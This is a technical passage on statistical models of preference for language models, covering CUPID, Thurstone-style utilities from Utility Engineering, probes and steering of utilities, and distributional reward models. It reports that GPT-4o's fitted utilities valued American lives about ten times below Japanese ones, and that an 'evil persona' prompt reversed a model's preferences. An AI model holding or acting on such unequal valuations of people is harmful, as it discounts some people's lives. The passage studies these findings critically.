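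Each language model then gets an optimistic estimate of its utility, averaged over the objectives. A comment such as "I need a cheap model" raises the scores of models that fit it. Expensive models lose points when spending runs ahead of the budget, and an optional penalty discourages repeated questions about the same model. The user next compares the two models with the highest totals.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID on 25 OpenAI models with 20 simulated users, played by a language model that judged the candidates from their specifications. CUPID found a suitable model for all 20 users, with or without the comments. A simple rule that mostly exploits the current favourite succeeded for 17, and a Bradley-Terry method based on the LMArena leaderboard for 13, or 14 with a cost constraint.

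They also ran blinded studies in which 51 people used CUPID and the leaderboard method side by side. CUPID's choices cost less and received similar or better quality ratings, and its advantage was clearest when people had goals that were hard to describe. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the probit link, because CUPID differs from the Bradley-Terry methods in several other ways.

### Does CUPID need the probit?

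Nguyen and colleagues write that they chose the probit because it fits naturally with Gaussian processes and gives well-calibrated uncertainty, while Bradley-Terry methods mainly produce point estimates and have limited support for principled uncertainty.

The first reason concerns how Bradley-Terry models are usually fitted rather than a limit of the likelihood. CUPID finds the most probable utilities and computes the curvature there, and both steps work with any smooth, log-concave likelihood, including the logistic. The optimistic estimates then depend only on means and variances. The reward models above combine a logistic likelihood with uncertainty, and Pólya-Gamma augmentation allows sampling from the exact logistic posterior.

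The choice of link makes little difference in the two-option example from the discussion of Gaussian processes, where the utilities of A and B have independent priors with variance 1 and A wins once. The logistic column uses the matched link σ(1.701d).

| After one win for A | Probit link | Matched logistic link |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable gap | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Variance, Laplace approximation | 1.06 | 1.00 |
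| Chance that A wins again, Laplace approximation | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Chance that A wins again, exact | 73.2% | 73.1% |

The Laplace approximation makes both links underestimate A's chance by about 3 percentage points. The links differ from each other by much less, so calibration depends more on the approximation than on the probit.

CUPID uses the probit's exact formula for the average probability of an answer when it updates the objectives. A logistic version would need a one-dimensional numerical integral for each objective, but this would take negligible time compared with generating two responses.

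Adding a temperature to the Bradley-Terry model sets the size of the noise, as σ does in CUPID's formula, and a developer can estimate either by maximising the marginal likelihood. This answers a further objection from Nguyen and colleagues, that the temperature requires heuristic tuning and lacks a clear probabilistic meaning. The probit is a reasonable choice here, mainly for convenience.

### A separate variance for each outcome

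Most of the models so far give every option noise of the same size. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, dropped this assumption when they measured the preferences of language models. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked each language model which of two it would prefer. Each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with its own mean μ_x and standard deviation σ_x. If the utilities are independent,

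P(x beats y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

This is Thurstone's Case III.

Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1. The last column shows the best Bradley-Terry fit if every pair is equally common in the data.

| Comparison | Separate variances | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 46% |
| A against C | 69% | 83% |
| B against C | 99.98% | 86% |

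No model with one score per outcome and a single increasing link, whether logistic, probit or any other, can fit the middle column. A usually beats B, so A's score must be higher than B's. A's lead over C must then be larger than B's lead over C, so A should beat C more than 99.98% of the time, but it does so only 69% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry fit also puts B first because B has more wins in total, while the separate-variance model puts A first because A has the higher mean. Both orders are arithmetically correct. B is the safer choice against a random opponent, but A wins most of its comparisons with each rival.

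Even with separate variances, the model can't represent a cycle of majority preferences, because the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. Separate variances also require more data. Once the zero point and unit are fixed, the model has 2n − 2 free parameters for n outcomes. With three outcomes, there are four parameters but only three observed proportions, so the data in the example could not determine the means and variances. With 500 outcomes, the 124,750 possible pairs far outnumber the 998 parameters.

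### Fitting the utilities

Asking about every pair would be expensive, so Mazeika and colleagues choose pairs in rounds:

1. Start with a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears equally often, and fit the model to the answers.
2. Among the pairs not yet asked about, find those whose fitted means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons.
3. Ask about a random batch of these pairs. If there are too few, relax the limits, then fill any remaining places with random pairs.
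4. Refit the model and repeat from step 2.

Mazeika and colleagues report that the rule gives better accuracy than random selection with the same number of questions. But the rule ignores the fitted variances. In the example, the means of A and B differ by 0.5, as do those of B and C, so the rule treats the two pairs alike, although the answer for B and C is almost certain. Information gain would take this difference in certainty into account.

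For most experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times, with the language model's usual sampling randomness. They also swapped the order of the options, because language models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging the results from the two orders turns this behaviour into a 50% preference. They interpret this behaviour as a way for a language model to express indifference when it has to choose, and they found that averaging clearly improved the fit.

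A plain bias towards one position could have the same effect. Suppose a language model's log odds of choosing x are 1 without any bias, and being listed first adds 3 while being listed second subtracts 3. It picks x 98% of the time when x comes first and 12% of the time when x comes second. The average is 55%, against 73% without the bias. Averaging still ranks the options correctly but makes a moderate preference look like near-indifference. The fit may then assign x a large variance that comes from the wording of the question.

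### Coherence in the choices

Mazeika and colleagues studied 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary language models, mostly from 2023 and 2024. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25% expected if the majority preference in each pair were random. Larger models also had stronger preferences, and the fitted utilities predicted their held-out choices more accurately.

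However, the accuracy figures provide little evidence about the noise model. The researchers computed them by converting each predicted probability into a choice of the more likely winner. That choice depends only on which mean is higher, so any model that puts the means in the same order gets the same accuracy, whatever its link function or variances. The results support a stable ranking, but a Bradley-Terry model might have recovered that ranking equally well.

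The lottery tests measure more than how a model ranks outcomes. The researchers estimated each lottery's utility from comparisons, then checked whether it equalled the probability-weighted average utility of its possible outcomes. Thurstone's model does not require this equality, since its unit of utility comes from the noise in the choices. The difference was nevertheless smaller in more capable models, even when they had to infer the probabilities from the description, as with the result of an election.

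Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. To compare quantities of different goods, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

U(N units of X) = a_X ln N + b_X

and calculated how many units of one good had the same utility as a given number of another. By this measure, GPT-4o treated roughly ten lives in the United States as equal to one in Japan. The calculation is sensitive to small errors. If two goods share a slope of a = 0.5, a difference of 1.15 in b gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1, and a difference of 1.5 gives 20 to 1. The direction of such a preference is therefore more reliable than its size.

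Mazeika and colleagues also changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B by training it to give answers in the same proportions as panels of citizens simulated with another language model. Llama's agreement with the panels' majority votes on held-out questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) fitted the same model to GPT-5.1's choices among 144 teaching scenarios, with all 10,296 pairs presented ten times each. The choices were 99.78% transitive, and the fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the majority choices. GPT-5.1 mostly agreed with a panel of educational experts where the experts agreed with each other. It differed from them mainly on contested questions, such as the role of AI in emotional support.

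The design makes some of this coherence easy to achieve. Each of the 48 principles has one scenario that follows it, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it, and about two thirds of the pairs compare scenarios of different types. A language model that always preferred following a principle to neutrality, and neutrality to contradiction, would be predictable on all these pairs. Guessing at random on the rest would still predict about 84% of its choices overall. The fitted utilities therefore explain more than this rule does, but by less than the headline figure suggests.

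### From choices to behaviour

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for the source of such utilities inside two open-weight language models. They fitted utilities to choices between tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

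The researchers also changed Gemma's hidden states directly, adding the probe's direction to those for one task and subtracting it from those for the other. Depending on the sign, the chance of choosing a given task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, while random directions of the same size had no effect. The fitted utilities therefore correspond to something in the hidden states that can control the choice.

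But a language model's preferences depend on the character it is playing. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to act as an evil persona, its utilities correlated slightly negatively with those of the default assistant (−0.15). The probe trained on the assistant still predicted the evil persona's utilities, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.24). A utility fitted under one prompt therefore predicts choices poorly under a very different one.

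Predicting a language model's choices is also different from predicting its effort. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest language models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, but these were still choices between outcomes. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models do better work when doing so would bring about an outcome they prefer.

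The researchers first fitted utilities for seven language models in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. A panel of language models compared the texts without seeing the sponsored outcomes.

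| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The confidence interval for the first row is 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is probably small. None of the 28 combinations of language model and task showed a reliable benefit. Requests for effort worked in 25 of them, so the language models could evidently produce better work and the judges could detect it.

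The size of the incentive is harder to judge. In three of the four areas, both outcomes save lives, and a consistent choice between them doesn't imply a large difference in value. In the example with separate variances, the means of B and C are only 0.5 apart, but B beats C almost every time because their noise is small. Zhou and Ackerman report that offering preferred outcomes produced no better work than offering no outcome. Their result is evidence against treating fitted utilities as general motives, but it doesn't rule out effects on other behaviour, such as which tasks a language model chooses.

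### Rewards as distributions

Giving each outcome its own variance is one step towards giving each response its own distribution. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) takes this further with a reward model that outputs a probability for every rating on a scale. It uses the language model's own probabilities for the rating tokens, so it doesn't need a new last layer. If p_A(s) is the probability that response A deserves rating s, then

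P(A beats B) = Σ p_A(s) × P(B's rating is below s),

where the sum runs over all ratings. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that people preferred.

The Bradley-Terry model is the special case of the continuous version in which every score follows a Gumbel distribution of the same fixed shape, with the ordinary reward as its location. The model in *Utility Engineering* is another special case, in which the scores follow normal distributions with separate variances. The continuous version matches Bradley-Terry exactly only if scores can take any value, because a Gumbel distribution has no upper or lower limit. A finite set of ratings can only approximate that distribution.

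A full distribution of scores can represent disagreement that a single score cannot. Suppose half of readers rate response A at 9 and the other half rate it at 1, while everyone rates B at 5 and C at 7. A wins half its comparisons with B and half with C, but C always beats B. Under Bradley-Terry, if A is evenly matched with both B and C, then B and C must be evenly matched with each other.

The model still treats the two ratings in a pair as independent, which fails when the same readers like both responses. Suppose half the readers like a certain style and rate A at 8 and a slightly improved version at 9, while the other half rate them at 1 and 2. Everyone prefers the improved version, but independent draws from the two distributions give it only a 75% chance of winning, because a quarter of the draws pair an 8 for A with a 2 for the improved version. This is the red-bus and blue-bus problem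 again, and a more detailed distribution for each response doesn't solve it.

The discrete formula also omits ties. If two responses are each equally likely to receive any of nine ratings, each wins 44% of the time and they tie 11% of the time. The two winning probabilities don't add up to 1, so the formula isn't a complete likelihood for forced choices. Adding half the tie probability to each winning probability would correct this. Without the correction, the training objective further favours separating the two distributions, even when people see little difference between the responses.

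Comparisons alone don't fix the meaning of the ratings, because any relabelling that keeps their order gives the same preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* adds labels of good, normal or bad to some responses and trains the model to put each labelled response's probability in the matching part of the rating scale. This supplies the absolute level that a Bradley-Terry reward lacks, but it requires asking people for rough ratings again.

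The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The table shows how a 32-billion-parameter version trained without the quality labels and DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward model scored on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Distributional model | Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench | 91.3 | 81.7 |
| PPE, preferences | 63.9 | 68.3 |
| PPE, correctness | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| RMB | 75.6 | 57.9 |

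Some of Reward Bench's test material is known to have leaked into training data. Without Reward Bench, the distributional model leads by 4.2 points on average, entirely because of RMB. The two reward models were also built on different language models, so we can't tell from these scores how much of the difference comes from predicting a distribution. Adding the quality labels raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average on the same three benchmarks from 68.5 to 68.9.
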